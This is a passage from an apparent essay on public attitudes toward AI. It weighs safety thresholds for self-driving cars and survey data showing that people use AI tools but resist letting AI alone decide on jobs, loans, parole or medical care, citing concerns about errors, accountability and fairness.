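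Another possible explanation is that many drivers think they are better than average. A driver who believes she is twice as safe as average should want a self-driving car to be twice as safe as average before she lets it drive, even if she has nothing against machines. If she overestimates her own driving, she is asking for more safety than she needs. But this can't easily explain the taxi results, because those participants imagined themselves as passengers either way.

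A strict rule could also lead to more deaths. Four times as safe means 75% fewer deaths, and five times as safe means 80% fewer. Kalra and Groves, policy researchers whose work Liu and colleagues discuss, compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They estimated that starting earlier could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 15 years, because the cars would replace worse drivers sooner and improve with experience.

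Liu and colleagues reply that introducing self-driving cars early could backfire. Cars that were only 10% safer would still kill many people, and the public reacts more strongly to a crash by a self-driving car than to an equivalent one by a human driver. If those deaths turned people against the cars, fewer people would use them and the cars would save fewer lives. Whether that would happen depends on how people would react over many years, which a survey of people who have never ridden in a self-driving car can't establish.

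It would also take a long time to prove that a fleet met the standard. Suppose human drivers have one death per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. To show that it was five times as safe, it would need about 1.5 billion such miles, and more if any deaths occurred. Minor crashes and injuries are much more common, so researchers could compare those rates sooner, but a car that avoids minor crashes isn't necessarily as good at avoiding fatal ones.

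Passengers can't learn from their own rides whether a driverless taxi is safer than a human driver. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in some cities, and a person who took 1,000 five-mile trips would probably come to feel safe. At the death rate for human driving, the chance of a death in those 5,000 miles is 1 in 20,000. At a fifth of that rate, it is 1 in 100,000. The passenger will almost certainly see no deaths in either case, so their comfort is no evidence of which rate is correct.

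### Using AI and being judged by it

People also distinguish sharply between using AI and letting it make decisions about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. But fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who gets medical treatment first.

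Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all in these decisions. Since 72% had used AI, at least 17% to 26% of adults, depending on the decision, must have used it while wanting it kept out of that decision. More people would accept AI in a supporting role, with 34% willing to let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole.

In its April 2025 survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people would be comfortable with AI doing four jobs.

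| Use of AI | Comfortable | Not comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Screening health insurance claims | 23% | 71% |
| Screening loan applications | 27% | 67% |
| Screening job applications | 30% | 64% |
| Helping police identify suspects | 53% | 42% |

The police result is surprising if people mainly fear serious errors, since a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. One of the Quinnipiac researchers suggests that people see facial recognition as protecting society rather than judging them personally. Most people also don't expect to be suspects, but almost everyone has applied for a job. The wording may have helped too, because the AI would "assist" the police but "screen" the applications, and screening sounds more like deciding on its own.

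The benefits people expect may matter as much as the errors. In Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), 41% of Americans named faster decisions as a top benefit of financial companies using AI, more than named any other benefit. But only 18% considered faster decisions a priority for improving financial services. Better customer service was a priority for 42%, but only 18% expected AI to provide it. Many of these people expect to take on a risk in return for a benefit that isn't a priority for them.

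### Objections that better accuracy wouldn't remove

Concern about errors is clearly part of the opposition. In the same report, 45% of people named errors as one of the biggest risks of financial companies using AI, and 41% named job losses. A more accurate system would address the worry about errors but not other objections.

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll came close to testing how much error the public will accept from a machine. It asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both.

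The 81% may still have cared only about accuracy, since a doctor and an AI can catch each other's mistakes and might be more accurate together than either is alone. They might also be less accurate than the AI alone, because people are often bad at combining their own judgement with an aid's. Either way, a patient may want a doctor to explain the result and take responsibility for it.

Someone whose bank refuses them a loan may want to know why, correct a mistake in their records and appeal to a person who can change the decision. A system that is right 99% of the time might still offer none of these. An appeal is also often the applicant's only way to check the system's output. People may therefore want a human to make the final decision because they want fewer errors, someone accountable, or both. The Rutgers figures don't separate these reasons.

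Fairness is different again, because a system can become more accurate and more unequal at the same time. Suppose a bank's old and new systems wrongly refuse these (invented) shares of people who would have repaid a loan:

| Group | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (80% of these applicants) | 5% | 2% |
| Smaller group (20%) | 30% | 22% |
| Everyone | 10% | 6% |

The new system makes fewer mistakes in both groups, but people in the smaller group are now 11 times as likely as the others to be wrongly denied a loan, up from six times. Someone who objects to the old system's errors should welcome the new one, but someone who objects to the inequality might like it less.

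For some decisions, nobody can properly measure a machine's accuracy. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. The same is true of rejected job applicants and prisoners denied parole. A company can then claim high accuracy on the cases it can see, while the people it wrongly turned away can't prove the mistake.

Disputes about risk may always have been partly about this kind of power. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1982 argument by Otway and Thomas that the real issue behind research on public fears was whether institutions had a right to make the decisions, and who got the benefits and the hazards. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk is still useful, though it can't settle every question. For AI, both views seem partly right. People worry about the mistakes, but in the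 accuracy question about medical scans, they still did not want the machine in sole charge when its disadvantage was removed.

Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* points out that people often don't know an AI system has evaluated them. In a Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Disclosure alone wouldn't make decisions more accurate, but a rejected applicant who knew about the AI could at least ask a person to review the decision.
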